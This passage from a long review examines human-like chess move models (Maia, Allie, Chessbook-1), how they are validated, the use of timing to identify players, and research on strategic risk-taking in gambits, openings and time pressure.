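Guessing would succeed less than 0.1% of the time. A single model with both kinds of information did better than two separate models combined, which reached 73.1%. Healey thinks the single model did better because it can learn how long a player spends on particular kinds of moves.

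In a comparison during the project, splitting the games at random instead of into earlier and later ones raised the clock-only result from 30% to 46%, because games from the same evening could appear on both sides of the split. Some early clock-only results of about 99% came from mistakes in the test's design.

Healey also reports that players use their clocks differently after a loss, even when their moves do not change significantly. Chess players use the word "tilt" for playing differently or worse after a loss. If the finding holds, models that receive only the moves would miss this change. The finding comes from one programmer's project, however, and the loss may not be the cause, since players may also be tired by then or face a different kind of opponent.

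The identification result indicates that players have stable timing habits, so the clock readings used in the clock-aware models carry some information about who is playing as well as how much time pressure they are under. This makes it more plausible that part of the clock's apparent effect on blunders comes from differences between fast and slow players.

### Privacy and imitation

These methods could expose people who want to stay anonymous. McIlroy-Young and colleagues warn that someone could use their network to link a player's secret account to a public one, and that most players would probably be surprised by how few games this takes. They add that people with little power in society often benefit most from anonymity. They defend the research by arguing that chess is a fairly harmless place to measure the risk before anyone applies similar methods to speech, driving or phone records.

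In all of these identification tests, the unknown player was one of the candidates. Someone trying to identify the player behind a real account couldn't assume this, and might wrongly choose the candidate whose play was most similar. For the personalised Maia networks, McIlroy-Young and colleagues propose rejecting a match when even the best network predicts too few of the player's moves.

Imitation raises different problems. The same researchers point out that people could practise against a model of a particular opponent before meeting them, or use a model to replace someone's work. A cheat could also use human-like moves to avoid detection, though these would be weaker than an engine's. The researchers removed usernames from their data partly for this reason. Carlson and Hanna, by contrast, model named grandmasters. Carlson also names online accounts, but only those whose owners are publicly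 known.

McIlroy-Young and colleagues suggest that players can make themselves harder to recognise by using different openings on different accounts. They concede that this puts the burden on the people who need protection. It also doesn't disguise how a player uses the clock.

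## Whether a good predictor also plays at human strength

A human-like move model only produces probabilities, so to play a game it also needs a rule for choosing moves. It can always play the most probable move, or it can sample, which means drawing a move at random according to the probabilities. The rule affects how well the program plays, even though the model's predictions stay the same.

### Why the top move is often better than the players

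In the earlier example of a position with four moves, players with a certain rating chose A, B, C and D 50%, 30%, 15% and 5% of the time. Suppose now that A is the best move and that B loses 40 centipawns, C loses 150 and D loses 400. On average, these players lose

0.50 × 0 + 0.30 × 40 + 0.15 × 150 + 0.05 × 400 = 54.5 centipawns

A perfect model that samples its moves also loses 54.5 centipawns on average. If it always chooses the most likely move, it plays A and loses nothing, although it was trained on the moves of people who err half the time.

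A program that always plays the most popular move avoids the mistakes that differ from person to person but repeats the ones that most people share. Suppose instead that A loses 150 centipawns, B is the best move, C loses 40 and D still loses 400. The players lose 101 centipawns on average, because 30% of them find B, while the program plays A and loses 150 every time. Over a whole game, the program outplays the people it learned from if their most popular moves are usually better than their average moves.

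A model matches human moves most often when it always plays its most probable move, but its error rate is then a misleading measure of how often people make mistakes.

### The Maia bots on Lichess

The 2020 Maia networks show this effect in real games. CSSLab, Maia's research group, put three of them on Lichess as bots, with target ratings of 1100, 1500 and 1900. According to *ChessArena* (2025), a study of how well language models play chess, the 1100 network is rated about 1600 on sites where people play. If that rating is right, the bot is much stronger than the people it imitates, since a player rated 500 points above an opponent should score about 95%.

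Chance is unlikely to explain such a large gap. The site chessbenchllm, which rates language models, uses Maia networks as fixed reference points because they have played thousands of games on Lichess. But a bot's rating doesn't depend only on its moves. Bots don't get tired, they rarely run short of time, and their opponents have chosen to play a bot. In Allie's live trial, the nearest Maia network performed at about 1250 against players rated about 1100, making it about 150 points too strong rather than 500.

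### How far a model can outplay its training data

Zhang, Zhu and colleagues (2024), in *Transcendence*, studied when a model can play better than every person in its training data. (The first author is Edwin Zhang, not the Yiming Zhang who developed Allie.) They varied a setting called temperature, which covers the whole range between sampling and taking the top move. If z is the model's raw score for a move and τ is the temperature, the program plays the move with probability

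p(move) = e^(z/τ) / (sum of e^(z/τ) over all legal moves)

At τ = 1, this is ordinary sampling. As τ approaches zero, the program almost always plays the top move. The table applies the formula to the four-move example, with A as the best move.

| Temperature | A | B | C | D | Average loss (centipawns) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 50% | 30% | 15% | 5% | 54.5 |
| 0.75 | 57% | 29% | 11% | 3% | 39.3 |
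| 0.5 | 68% | 25% | 6% | 1% | 21.8 |
| Near 0 | 100% | 0% | 0% | 0% | 0 |

Zhang and colleagues prove that a model using ordinary sampling can't outperform the best player in its training data. They assume that every player contributes equally in every position, so a perfectly trained model learns the average of the players' move probabilities. Its expected result is then the average of theirs, which can't exceed the best player's.

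A low temperature avoids this limit because it works like a majority vote. In the simplest case, the model learns from one player who usually finds the best move but sometimes moves at random. The random moves are spread over many alternatives, so the best move remains the most common, and the model plays better than that player if its temperature is low enough.

The second case involves several players with different strengths. Suppose one player always finds the best move in openings, another in middlegames and a third in endgames. In the other two phases, each picks at random from four moves, one of which is the best. If the three phases are equally common, each player finds the best move half the time. In an endgame, the specialist always plays the best move and the other two play it a quarter of the time, so the model gives the best move a probability of 50% and each alternative about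 17%. The same is true in the other phases, so a program that plays the model's most probable move always finds the best move, although each player finds it only half the time.

The effect depends on players making different mistakes. If all three fell for the same trap, the majority vote would fall for it too.

#### The experiment

To test this, Zhang and colleagues trained transformers with 50 million parameters on Lichess games from 2023. One model learned only from players rated up to 1000, another from those up to 1300 and a third from those up to 1500. The models read the games as text, without ratings or a diagram of the board.

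Each model played 100 games against each of three levels of Stockfish. At a temperature of 0.001, the models trained on players rated up to 1000 and up to 1300 both reached a rating of around 1500. They exceeded the highest rating in their training data only at low temperatures, as the theory predicts. Stockfish's ratings are estimates based on games against the Maia bots, so any distortion in the bots' ratings also affects the models' ratings, but the comparison between temperatures doesn't depend on them.

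The improvement came mostly from a few positions. In games by the model limited to 1000, lowering the temperature from 1 to 0.001 raised the expected chance of winning by an average of 2.15 percentage points per move, and by more than 5 points in some positions. The share of moves that matched Stockfish's first choice rose from 22.6% to 29.6%. This fits the idea that weak players often play reasonably until they make a serious mistake, and that different players make it at different moments.

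Majority voting removed only some of the errors. Even at the lowest temperature, the model limited to 1000 was weaker than Stockfish's lowest level, which the researchers rated at about 1550. Its remaining mistakes must include both errors that many players share and faults of the network itself.

The model trained on games with a rating cap of 1500 did not play above that rating. Zhang and colleagues think its training games were too uniform for voting to help. In about 3,000 common positions, mainly from openings and endgames, they found that players' choices became less varied as the rating cap rose. Another possible explanation is that networks of this size, which have to work out the board from text, can't play much better than 1500 whatever games they learn from.

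### When rare moves make a model too weak

Sampling avoids this extra strength only if the model's probabilities are accurate, including those for moves that people hardly ever play. Marcus Buffett, who developed Chessbook-1, gives an extreme example in which a model puts 95% of its probability on the right move and 5% on strange blunders. It would average two blunders in a 40-move game and would play only about 13% of such games without one.

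Much smaller errors can also matter. Suppose a position has 25 absurd moves that no person would play, and a model gives each a probability of 0.1%, for a total of 2.5%. If this happened on every turn, the program would play at least one absurd move in 64% of 40-move games. If each absurd move lost 600 centipawns, these moves would add 15 centipawns to the program's average loss per move.

The usual tests would hardly detect this. Accuracy wouldn't change, because the top move stays the same. Perplexity would rise by less than 3%, for example from 4.00 to 4.10.

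Lowering the temperature suppresses ordinary mistakes as well as absurd moves. In the four-move example, a temperature of 0.5 cuts D from 5% to under 1%, which would be an improvement if people never played D. But it also cuts C from 15% to 6%, even though people do play C 15% of the time. The developer could instead block all moves below some minimum probability, but this would also block the rare blunders that people make.

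The strongest players probably make absurd moves least often, so a model's absurd moves should weaken its imitations of those players the most. In Allie's live trial, the version that sampled moves without search came close to the strength of players rated about 1100 but fell far short of those rated about 2500.

#### Drawing every move separately

A program that samples from accurate probabilities for each position can still play unlike a person over several moves. *Improving in chess is hard* (2025), Marcus's account of an earlier model, describes how the model would pass up a possible sacrifice for many moves, then suddenly play it after an unrelated quiet move. He found this "very alien". A person usually decides once whether to sacrifice and sticks with that decision until something relevant changes.

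An invented example shows how this can happen. Suppose a sacrifice remains available for eight moves, and 10% of players make it at the first opportunity while the rest never do. A model that isn't given the earlier moves can't distinguish the first opportunity from the eighth, so it learns the average rate, about 1.4% per move. Over eight moves, the model sacrifices in about 10% of games, just as people do, but usually after the first opportunity, when no person would.

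Marcus reduced the problem by adding the squares the pieces had recently visited to the model's input. Models that receive earlier positions or moves, such as Maia-3 and Allie, can learn the difference in a similar way.

### Chessbook-1, Maia-3 and Allie 2.0

In October 2026 Marcus compared Chessbook-1 with Maia-3 and Allie 2.0. He has an interest in the result, because he makes Chessbook-1 and uses it for practice games on his training site, Chessbook. But he tested all three models on the same positions, from games played after the models' training data ended. That makes the comparison fairer than his earlier one, which used his model's accuracy on one set of positions and Maia-2's published accuracy on another.

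He used two test sets, both from Lichess games played in September 2026:

- **All games.** This set has 30,000 random positions from rated games at every speed and rating, including time scrambles. About a third are from bullet games.
- **Blitz games.** This set has 28,000 positions, with 4,000 from each of seven rating bands between 600 and above 2600. It leaves out time scrambles, to match the conditions Maia-3 was trained for.

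The table shows the blitz results and the grades from 0 to 100 that Marcus gave each model. The typical probability is the geometric mean of the probabilities a model gave to the moves people played. It equals the inverse of perplexity.

| | Chessbook-1 | Maia-3 | Allie 2.0 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Parameters | 199 million | 79 million | 5.6 billion |
| Blitz accuracy | 57.3% | 57.3% | 57.5% |
| Typical probability of the human's move, blitz | 27.3% | 27.6% | 27.9% |
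| Grade for predicting moves | 96 | 85 | 99 |
| Grade for matching strength | 81 | 56 | 48 |
| Grade for time scrambles | 84 | 57 | 99 |
| Grade for predicting thinking time | 98 | – | 73 |
| Grade for predicting the winner | 97 | 80 | 99 |

Marcus calls the blitz result a statistical tie. The difference exceeded the margin of error only in the 600–1000 rating band, where Chessbook-1 was more than a point behind the other two. Maia-2 predicted 50% of the blitz moves, and versions of Stockfish limited to the players' ratings predicted between 24% and 40%.

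The models differed more on the set with all kinds of games. Allie 2.0 was the most accurate between ratings of 1000 and 2400. Its lead was largest between 2200 and 2400, where it predicted 60.1% of moves, compared with 57.3% for Chessbook-1 and 56.4% for Maia-3. Above 2400, Allie 2.0 and Chessbook-1 both reached 61.6% and Maia-3 reached 58.6%, but that group had only 657 positions. Chessbook-1's lead over Maia-3 was largest in bullet games and when players had only seconds left.

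#### Similar accuracy, different strength

The three models were almost equally accurate on blitz moves, but their grades for matching strength ranged from 48 to 81. Allie 2.0, the best predictor overall, got the lowest grade. Marcus says that Maia-3 plays too well at low ratings and that Allie 2.0's strength drifts from the target at both low and high ratings. He describes Chessbook-1 as the only one that plays at the right strength throughout.

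Marcus devised the grades himself, and they have no natural unit. A difference of 33 between two models can't be converted into rating points, and equal differences on two measures need not be equally important. Chessbook-1 and Maia-3 tied on blitz accuracy but are 11 apart on his grade for predicting moves. A developer also chooses which abilities to grade, and has usually spent months improving the same ones. Still, Marcus gives Allie 2.0 the highest grade on three of the five measures, so the scorecard doesn't simply favour his own product.

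*Temporal Conditioning for Human Behavioral Cloning in Chess* independently supports Maia-3's low grade for time scrambles. It found that Maia-3 trailed a clock-aware model by the most when players had almost no time left. No comparable study has checked the grades for strength.

Monroe and colleagues left moves made in time trouble out of Maia-3's training data, so the model trained on few of the blunders people make in a hurry. This may explain part of its excess strength. A model that doesn't take the clock as input plays too well in time trouble for a similar reason. But the missing data can't be the whole explanation, because stronger players also blunder under time pressure, and Marcus reports the excess strength mainly at low ratings.

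### What a full validation would check

A model that passes one test of human-likeness can fail another, so a full validation would need at least six.

| Test | Question it answers | Models tested so far |
|---|---|---|
| Move accuracy | Is the most probable move the one people play? | All the main models |
| Likelihood | Do the probabilities match people's choices, including less common ones? | Most models since Maia-2 |
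| Size and frequency of errors | Do sampled moves lose as much as people's moves, and as often? | The clock-aware and time-blind models of 2026 |
| Strength in play | Does the program score about 50% against people with the target rating? | The 2020 Maia networks and Allie |
| Timing | Does it think for as long as people do, and on the same moves? | Allie, Allie 2.0, Chessbook-1, ChessMimic and the clock-aware models |
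| Blind judgement | Can people tell it from a human opponent? | The 2020 Maia networks |

Accuracy is the most widely used of these tests because it needs only recorded games, but Sogliuzzo and colleagues found that it can fall even as a model's overall pattern of moves gets closer to a player's. Measuring errors requires an engine in addition to the games. The measurement should cover both the average loss and the spread of losses, because one blunder of 400 centipawns and ten slips of 40 add up to the same loss but affect a game very differently.

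Testing strength and blind judgement requires live games with people, which are slower and more expensive. None of the models has gone through all six tests. The best evidence on strength comes from the 2025 version of Allie, though its opponents knew they were playing a bot. The clock-aware models have the best evidence on errors, but nobody has reported testing them in live games.

#### A blind test of Maia

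In *Turing Tests in Chess*, Eisma, Koerts and de Winter (2024) ran a blind test with the Maia network for 1100-rated players. The 24 participants had an average Lichess blitz rating of about 1560, with ratings converted from other systems where necessary. Each played eight games, two against each of four opponents: a person rated about 1136, Maia, a weakened Stockfish and Stockfish at full strength. After each game, participants said whether they thought the opponent was a human or an engine.

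The researchers tried to remove clues other than the moves. Each game started at move 10 from a different, roughly equal position, so neither side could rely on a memorised opening. An experimenter entered all the opponents' moves and took about ten seconds over each, so thinking time could not serve as a clue.

| Opponent | Games in which participants judged it human |
|---|---|
| Person | 34 of 48 (71%) |
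| Maia | 33 of 48 (69%) |
| Weakened Stockfish | 18 of 48 (38%) |
| Stockfish at full strength | 12 of 48 (25%) |

Participants judged Maia to be human almost exactly as often as they did the real person. But with only 48 games per opponent, the true rates could differ by almost 20 percentage points.

Participants also used words such as "strange" and "weird" more often against the weakened Stockfish than against any other opponent. That engine lowers its strength by occasionally choosing a worse move, so it combines very strong play with mistakes that people would rarely make. Stronger participants tended to judge Maia to be human more often, though the sample was too small to rule out chance.

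The largest problem is that the opponents differed in strength as well as style. The human opponent and Maia were the two weakest, and the participants mostly beat both. Eisma and colleagues acknowledge that people may have labelled weak opponents human and strong ones engines, in which case Maia passed partly because it lost. The results also fit poorly with the rating of 1600 that *ChessArena* gives the same network, since an opponent that strong should have won about half the games. The ten-second rule may have hurt Maia, though, because each side had five minutes for the whole game, which left Maia time for only about 30 moves.

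Blunders weren't a reliable sign of whether an opponent was a person or an engine. Some participants took a simple mistake as proof that they were facing a person, while others took the same kind of mistake as a sign of an engine imitating a weak player. Judgements in such a test depend partly on what people expect computers to do.

#### Clues outside the moves

A chess.com blog post, *Can You Tell if You're Playing a Bot?*, describes a smaller and less formal test. Participants played three five-minute games each, two against people and one against a Maia network for players rated about 1500. They learned only afterwards that one opponent had been a bot, and then guessed which. The organiser reports that 73% of guesses were correct, but lists only five participants. If each person's answer counted as three guesses, one per game, then three of the five identified the bot. At least three would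 do so by luck about a fifth of the time.

The most useful clues that Maia was a bot were that it did not resign and did not speed up when short of time. The second was partly because the organiser had to enter Maia's moves by hand. Maia also sometimes allowed checkmate in one move while it was far ahead. One participant thought this made it seem human, another thought it gave the bot away, and the organiser, who had spent months at a rating of about 1500, thought players at that level would not do it.

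Studies in which people know they are dealing with a program can't replace blind tests. In Yang's *Behavioral Insights from Human-AI Collaboration Within Hand-and-Brain Chess*, eight players shared control of their moves with a Maia network. They knew it was an AI but didn't know its rating. Some took its unexpected moves as signs of superior insight, although it was built to imitate 1500-rated players.

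Eisma and colleagues recommend repeating their test with participants, human opponents and programs of similar strength. A test of the newer models could also use their predictions of thinking times and resignations during play, which would show whether these remove the clues that revealed Maia as a program.

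## Risk-taking in a billion online games and in the choice of opening

A move that an engine rates as a mistake can still be a good choice against a person. The rating is based on the opponent's best reply, which people often miss. A player who expects this may prefer a move that wins quickly unless the opponent answers precisely. Some of the mistakes identified by engines in human games may therefore be deliberate risks.

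### The spread over the opponent's replies

Chess has no dice, so the risk in a move comes from not knowing how the opponent will reply. Carow and Witzig (2024), in *Time Pressure and Strategic Risk-Taking in Professional Chess*, define the strategic risk of a move as the variance of its outcomes over those replies. A safe move leaves the player about equally well off whatever the opponent does. If p(r) is the probability of reply r and V(r) is the player's expected score after it, then

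mean = Σ p(r) × V(r)

variance = Σ p(r) × (V(r) − mean)²

The square root of the variance is the standard deviation, which is easier to read because it has the same units as the score.

The idea comes from simple games in economics. In an example that Carow and Witzig adapt, one option yields 25 or 14, depending on what the other player does, and another always yields 18. If 25 and 14 are equally likely, the first option yields 19.5 on average, so someone who takes the certain 18 gives up 1.5 on average to avoid the risk.

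An invented chess position works the same way. The player can choose between a quiet move and a gambit, which offers material, usually a pawn, for a quick attack. The opponent has three plausible replies to each.

| Move and opponent | Expected scores after the replies | Probabilities | Mean | Standard deviation |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Quiet move, equal opponent | 0.50, 0.48, 0.52 | 40%, 30%, 30% | 0.50 | 0.015 |
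| Gambit, equal opponent | 0.30, 0.60, 0.90 | 40%, 35%, 25% | 0.555 | 0.24 |
| Gambit, stronger opponent | 0.30, 0.60, 0.90 | 70%, 20%, 10% | 0.42 | 0.20 |

An engine values each move by the reply that is worst for the player, which gives 0.48 for the quiet move and 0.30 for the gambit. By that standard the gambit loses 18 percentage points, well over the 10-point threshold that the Maia studies use for a blunder. Against an equal opponent, however, the gambit scores 5.5 points more on average than the quiet move. Against the stronger opponent it is a mistake, because it averages 0.42 and the quiet move averages at least 0.48. If the two weaker replies keep their relative frequencies, the gambit is the better choice as long as the opponent finds the best reply less than about 53% of the time.

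The gambit is the riskier move against both opponents. A player who cared only about the average result would still choose it against the equal opponent, so that choice doesn't show a taste for risk. Against the stronger opponent, the gambit has a worse average result as well as a larger spread, so a player who chooses it either likes risk or has misjudged the opponent.

In a game without draws, the spread over replies wouldn't matter to a player who only wants to win. An overall winning chance of 50% is the same whether every reply leaves it at 50% or half the replies raise it to 90% and the rest cut it to 10%. With draws, an expected score of 0.5 can mean a certain draw or an even chance of winning and losing. The spread therefore affects results mainly by changing how many games end in a draw.

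### Programs that expect mistakes

Engine developers know that the assumption of a perfect opponent is often false. *Giraffe* (2015), which describes an engine built around a neural network, gives the example of a move that is better unless the opponent finds an extremely complicated reply. Almost all engines reject such moves, because counting on mistakes is risky.

This caution can make an engine miss chances that carry no risk. In a position from *Bridging the Human-AI Knowledge Gap* (2023), DeepMind's AlphaZero played a pawn move as Black that practically forced a draw, having calculated that the position was drawn anyway. A player who commented on the position called the move "practically definitely a wrong move", since Black could have waited for White to go wrong while still being able to draw. The alternatives had a wider spread of outcomes, but none was worse than a draw, so a large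 standard deviation doesn't always mean a greater risk of losing.

To exploit mistakes, a program needs an estimate of how likely each one is, which a human-like move model can supply. Hamade, McIlroy-Young and colleagues tried this in a form of team chess in *Designing Skill-Compatible AI* (2024). Each team had a strong program and a weak player, Maia 1100, and a coin toss before every move decided which of the two would play it. The researchers' program took into account who might make the next two moves, used Maia to predict the weak players' choices, and picked the move with the highest expected chance of winning.

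The program's team scored 66.5% against a team led by a small version of Leela, although the same program scored only 14% against Leela in ordinary chess. Part of its advantage came from leaving its partner with moves that Maia could handle. It also increased the size of the opposing Maia's errors by 1.38 percentage points of winning chances, an effect that Hamade and colleagues call tricking. Leela's moves did not have this effect. However, the program consulted the same Maia it was playing against, so its opponent was easier to predict than a real person would be.

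### A billion online games

Holdaway and Vul (2021), in *Risk-taking in adversarial games*, used more than a billion online chess games to study the risk that comes from another person's decisions, unlike the risk in a lottery, which comes from chance. They developed an algorithm to calculate how risky each move is, and found that players took different amounts of risk depending on the state of the game and the opponent. Experts and novices adjusted to their opponents differently.

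These findings count against the idea that each player applies a fixed appetite for risk to every move, but they could arise without any appetite for risk. In the invented example, a player who wanted only the highest average score would choose the gambit against one opponent and the quiet move against another. Experts and novices would also differ if experts were better at judging which replies an opponent is likely to miss. A losing player may make risky moves because few safe ones are available. To identify a preference for risk, researchers have to compare the move a player chose with the others available in the same position.

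They also need probabilities for the replies. In openings they can count the replies in an archive. In middlegames, a model such as Maia-3 could estimate the probabilities for an opponent of any rating, but small errors in those estimates matter. If a model gave the gambit's worst refutation 45% instead of 40% and the opponent's worst reply 20% instead of 25%, the gambit's average would drop from 0.555 to 0.525, leaving less than half its original lead over the quiet move. Human-like move models tend to be least reliable on bad moves, such as the opponent's worst reply.

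### What gambits cost against people

Real gambits show how far an engine's verdict can be from the result against people. Maharaj, Polson and Turk (2021), in *Gambits*, examined nine positions from well-known gambits. For each, they took the common replies from a database of about two million expert games and had Stockfish evaluate the position after every reply. They converted its scores, in pawns, into winning chances:

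winning chance = 1 / (1 + 10^(−advantage/4))

One of the positions comes from the Stafford Gambit, in which Black gives up a central pawn for active pieces.

| White's reply | How often experts played it | Black's winning chance afterwards |
|---|---|---|
| Pawn to h3 | 20% | 19% |
| Bishop to e2 | 60% | 48% |
| Queen to e2 | 7% | 28% |
| Pawn to d3 | 7% | 71% |
| Bishop to c4 | 6% | 71% |

Stockfish puts Black's chance at 19%, based on White replying with the pawn move to h3. When the replies are weighted by how often experts played them, Black's chance is 44%, with a standard deviation of 16 points. It was about 42% on the same scale before Black offered the gambit, so the gambit did not lower Black's chance in this line. The gambit works much less well in another line, where 59% of the experts found the best reply and Black's weighted chance is about 29%.

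Across all nine positions, the gambit player's winning chance averages 52% before the gambit. It falls to about 38% if the opponent finds the best reply, but only to about 50% when replies are weighted by how often experts played them. The gambits therefore do much less harm against human opponents, even experts, than they would against best play.

That comparison makes gambits look somewhat better than they are. Maharaj and colleagues chose critical moments at which the opponent could easily make a mistake, and the engine's scores assume perfect play after the reply. Some of the frequencies also seem to come from very few games. In one position, experts chose one reply 50% of the time and four others 12% each, which is what a sample of eight games would give.

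Maharaj and colleagues draw the opposite conclusion, that gambits are irrational. They argue that people play them out of a preference for positive skewness, meaning a small chance of a large gain, as in a lottery. But they judge rationality against perfect replies, and their calculations don't support the claim about skewness. They report a gambit's weighted chance of success as only 9.38%, but that is the average contribution of a single reply. Adding up the contributions of all the replies in a position gives about 47%. Their skewness figures appear to contain a related error. Their table gives +1.45 for the Stafford position, but applying their own formula to the winning chances in the table gives about −0.2, which means that large losses are slightly more prominent than large gains, unlike in a lottery.

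### Reading risk from the opening

Most studies of risk in chess have classified whole openings instead of single moves. In *Strategic Behavior across Gender*, Gerdes and Gränsmark (2010) asked eight experts, five men and three women, to label 500 categories of opening as solid or aggressive, separately for White and Black. A label counted if at least six of the eight agreed. Players chose solid openings in about 47% of cases and aggressive ones in 20%, and the rest were unclear. Carow and Witzig found that their move-by-move measure of risk correlates strongly with a similar classification, which gives such labels some independent support.

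Gerdes and Gränsmark applied the labels to 1.4 million tournament games from 1997 to 2007, in which at least one player was rated 2000 or higher. After adjustment for age, rating, region and number of games, women were about two percentage points more likely than men to choose a solid opening and about two points less likely to choose an aggressive one. The gap in aggressive openings persisted at every level of strength.

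Men also chose solid openings about 1.3 points less often against women than against men. This compares games played by the same man, so lasting differences between men can't explain the gap. Women showed no such change, though they chose aggressive openings somewhat more often against higher-rated women.

The researchers call the men's behaviour irrational because men playing against women had a win rate 1.5 percentage points higher with solid openings. But they left out drawn games, and solid openings are supposed to produce more draws. For example, a player rated 100 points above the opponent might win 47% of games, draw 34% and lose 19% with a solid opening, and win 54%, draw 20% and lose 26% with an aggressive one. Both openings give an expected score of 0.64, but if draws are left out, the solid opening wins 71% of games and the aggressive one 68%. Men in the sample were rated about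 100 points higher than women on average, so this effect could account for the whole difference.

#### Risk from the first move alone

In *Influence of Experts' Domain-specific Knowledge on Risk Taking in Adversarial Situations*, Chassy and Gobet (2020) used game results instead of expert opinion, measuring the spread of wins, draws and losses after White's first move in 1.47 million games.

| White's first move | Wins | Draws | Losses | White's average score | Standard deviation |
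|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| King's pawn to e4 | 39.6% | 26.8% | 33.7% | 53.0% | 42.7% |
| Pawn to d4 or c4, or knight to f3 | 38.9% | 30.2% | 30.9% | 54.0% | 41.6% |

Chassy and Gobet call e4 risky and the other three moves conservative because e4 leads to fewer draws. In a separate set of 73,341 games by players rated 1600 to 2399, White chose e4 54% of the time. The share fell from 57% among players rated below 1800 to 52% among those rated 2200 or above. They suggest that experts see more of what could go wrong and become more averse to losing.

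The first move is a very rough guide to risk. Gerdes and Gränsmark note that after White plays e4 and Black replies e6, it is too early to call the opening solid or aggressive, because White can still choose either kind two moves later. The difference in spread between the two groups of first moves is also only 1.1 points. Chassy and Gobet themselves call the measure "somewhat arbitrary" and the effects small. They add that many chess books encourage club players to open aggressively, so weaker players may choose e4 because they are following that advice.

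The researchers also could not establish whether players adapt to the opponent. The lowest-rated players used e4 less than usual against the highest-rated players, and the highest-rated players did the same against the lowest-rated, but each pairing had fewer than 400 games.

#### National groups

*Risk taking in adversarial situations* (2015), an earlier study by the same researchers, compared the first moves of players from different parts of the world. It covered 667,599 games by players rated at least 2000. The researchers grouped players' countries into the "civilizations" proposed by the political scientist Samuel Huntington, using the dominant group where a country had several. The share of games that White opened with e4 ranged from 42% in the group they call Jewish, which consists of Israel, to 57% in the group they call Buddhist. They describe this as a difference of about 35% in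 the use of the riskiest strategy.

The difference in results is tiny. The spread was 41.5% after e4, 40.0% after d4 and 40.6% after other first moves. If these figures applied equally to everyone, the boldest group's opening choices would make its average spread only about 0.2 percentage points higher than the most cautious group's.

The Western group also had far more games than the Buddhist one, 366,865 against 2,060. A few very active players could dominate a sample that small, and their games aren't independent evidence about a culture because each player tends to repeat the same openings. Players in one country may also share trainers and books. The researchers wanted to learn about how countries behave in political conflicts, but the choice between two sound first moves is weak evidence for that.

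In *Risk taking in adversarial situations*, Chassy and Gobet also compared how often players of similar strength agreed to a draw before move 15. The groups differed here too, except among players rated 2600 or above, and every group agreed to these early draws in fewer than 10% of its games. An early draw is a clearer sign of avoiding risk than a first move is, but Chassy and Gobet point out that it also saves energy during a long tournament.

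### Tension on the board

Players can also limit risk after the opening by exchanging pieces and simplifying the position. Cerioli, Lee and Servedio (2025), in *AI sustains higher strategic tension than humans in chess*, measured how much they do this. They treat a position as a network with links for three relationships: a piece attacks an enemy piece, defends one of its own, or controls an empty square that an enemy piece could enter. They write the links as a matrix A and define tension as its largest eigenvalue, the largest number λ for which

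A × x = λ × x

has a solution x other than zero. The value lies between the average and the highest number of links per piece or square, counting some links double. It is high when well-connected pieces are linked to one another, so that one move or capture affects many others.

Cerioli and colleagues compared 1,200 games between grandmasters with 1,200 tournament games between Stockfish and Leela. Tension peaked higher in the human games, typically between the 30th and 60th half-moves, but then fell faster. The engines kept more pieces on the board and sustained tension for longer. The researchers attribute the human peak partly to memorised openings, which lead to crowded positions that people simplify once they have to think for themselves.

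In human games, total tension over the first 150 half-moves rose almost in a straight line with rating, and was slightly higher in rapid than in blitz. Longer games could explain part of this, since the total grows with every move. Stockfish's tension also rose when it searched more deeply. These patterns fit the researchers' suggestion that a player must calculate well to keep a complicated position under control.

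Tension measures the connections between pieces, while strategic risk depends on the outcomes of likely replies. A crowded position can be safe if every sensible reply leads to equality, and a five-piece endgame can be risky if the result depends on a single king move. Stronger players can therefore choose slightly safer openings, as Chassy and Gobet found, and still play games with more tension. Sustaining tension need not reflect a taste for risk, since engines also do it, and a person who simplifies may be avoiding calculation that they expect to do badly.

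### Other reasons for a risky move

Habit explains many choices of opening. According to Gerdes and Gränsmark, players keep most of their openings for years because learning them takes so much work. Openings are stable enough to identify most very active Lichess players, as described earlier. Someone who has played the same gambit since childhood isn't deciding anew in each game how much risk to take, although temperament may have influenced the original choice.

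The same problem affects evidence that risk-taking is a lasting trait. In *Risk Preferences*, Cameron, Maitra and colleagues followed players through about 10 million tournament games from more than 50 years. Risk-taking declined fastest before the age of about 30, levelled off between 40 and 60, and then declined slowly, though the pattern differed greatly between men and women. Players who took more risk than others tended to keep doing so, which could reflect either a stable preference or a stable set of habits.

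Preparation and skill change how risky a choice is. A player who has studied a gambit in depth knows how to meet the best reply, while the opponent may be seeing the position for the first time, so that player gets better results than the gambit's average suggests. A stronger player can also seek complications that would be reckless for a weaker one, because the opponent is more likely to make a mistake.

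Finally, the player may not have noticed the risk. Someone who overlooks the best reply to the invented gambit sees only the other two, which average 0.725. The gambit then looks much better than the quiet alternative and seems to have no drawback. Someone looking only at the moves could not tell this player from one who saw the danger and accepted it.

Clock readings might help to separate players who expected the best reply from players who overlooked it. Those who expected it should often have an answer ready, while the others will probably have to stop and think.

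## Risk-taking under time pressure at the chess World Cup

Carow and Witzig concluded that professional chess players choose slightly safer moves when they have less time. They studied tiebreaks at the FIDE World Cup, a knockout tournament for about 128 of the world's best players, because the rules set how much time the players had. Players who run short of time have usually used it up themselves, which makes the effect of time pressure hard to isolate. Someone who seeks complications has more to calculate and uses more time, so risky play and a short clock would go together even if the clock had no effect on anyone's choices.

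Carow and Witzig published a later version of the study in the *Journal of Economic Behavior & Organization* in 2025. The figures here come from their February 2024 discussion paper.

### A network that predicts the size of mistakes

The study's measure of risk depends on a neural network that estimates how hard a position is for a strong player. To train it, Carow and Witzig collected about two million games played since 1975 by professionals rated at least 2400, excluding World Cup games. They used Stockfish to measure the centipawn loss of every move, and the network learned to predict that loss from the board alone, without ratings or clock times.

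The network's design closely follows Maia's, with 8 × 8 grids as input and 12 blocks of convolutional layers. Maia gives a probability for every move, while this network produces a single number, the centipawns a strong player is expected to lose on the next move. Carow and Witzig call this the position's difficulty.

The network's training set contained 70.8 million moves from the first 80 half-moves of each game. It excluded positions in which either side led by more than two pawns, because Stockfish often reports large losses there that have little to do with difficulty. Any loss above 500 centipawns was counted as 500. Players lost nothing on 58% of the training moves, so a difficulty of 20 reflects a mix of perfect moves and occasional larger mistakes.

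The average position in their World Cup games had a difficulty of 18 or 19. A drawish endgame with opposite-coloured bishops scored 10, and a middlegame in which several pieces were under attack scored 93.

On positions not used in training, the network's predictions missed the actual loss by an average of 20.8 centipawns. Ridge regression, a much simpler method that adds up weighted features of the position, missed by 21.9 despite training on only a tenth of the data. Much of this error is unavoidable, since two grandmasters can reach the same position and only one blunders. Still, the narrow gap suggests that the network learned little about difficulty beyond what simple features of the board show.

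### The spread over five replies

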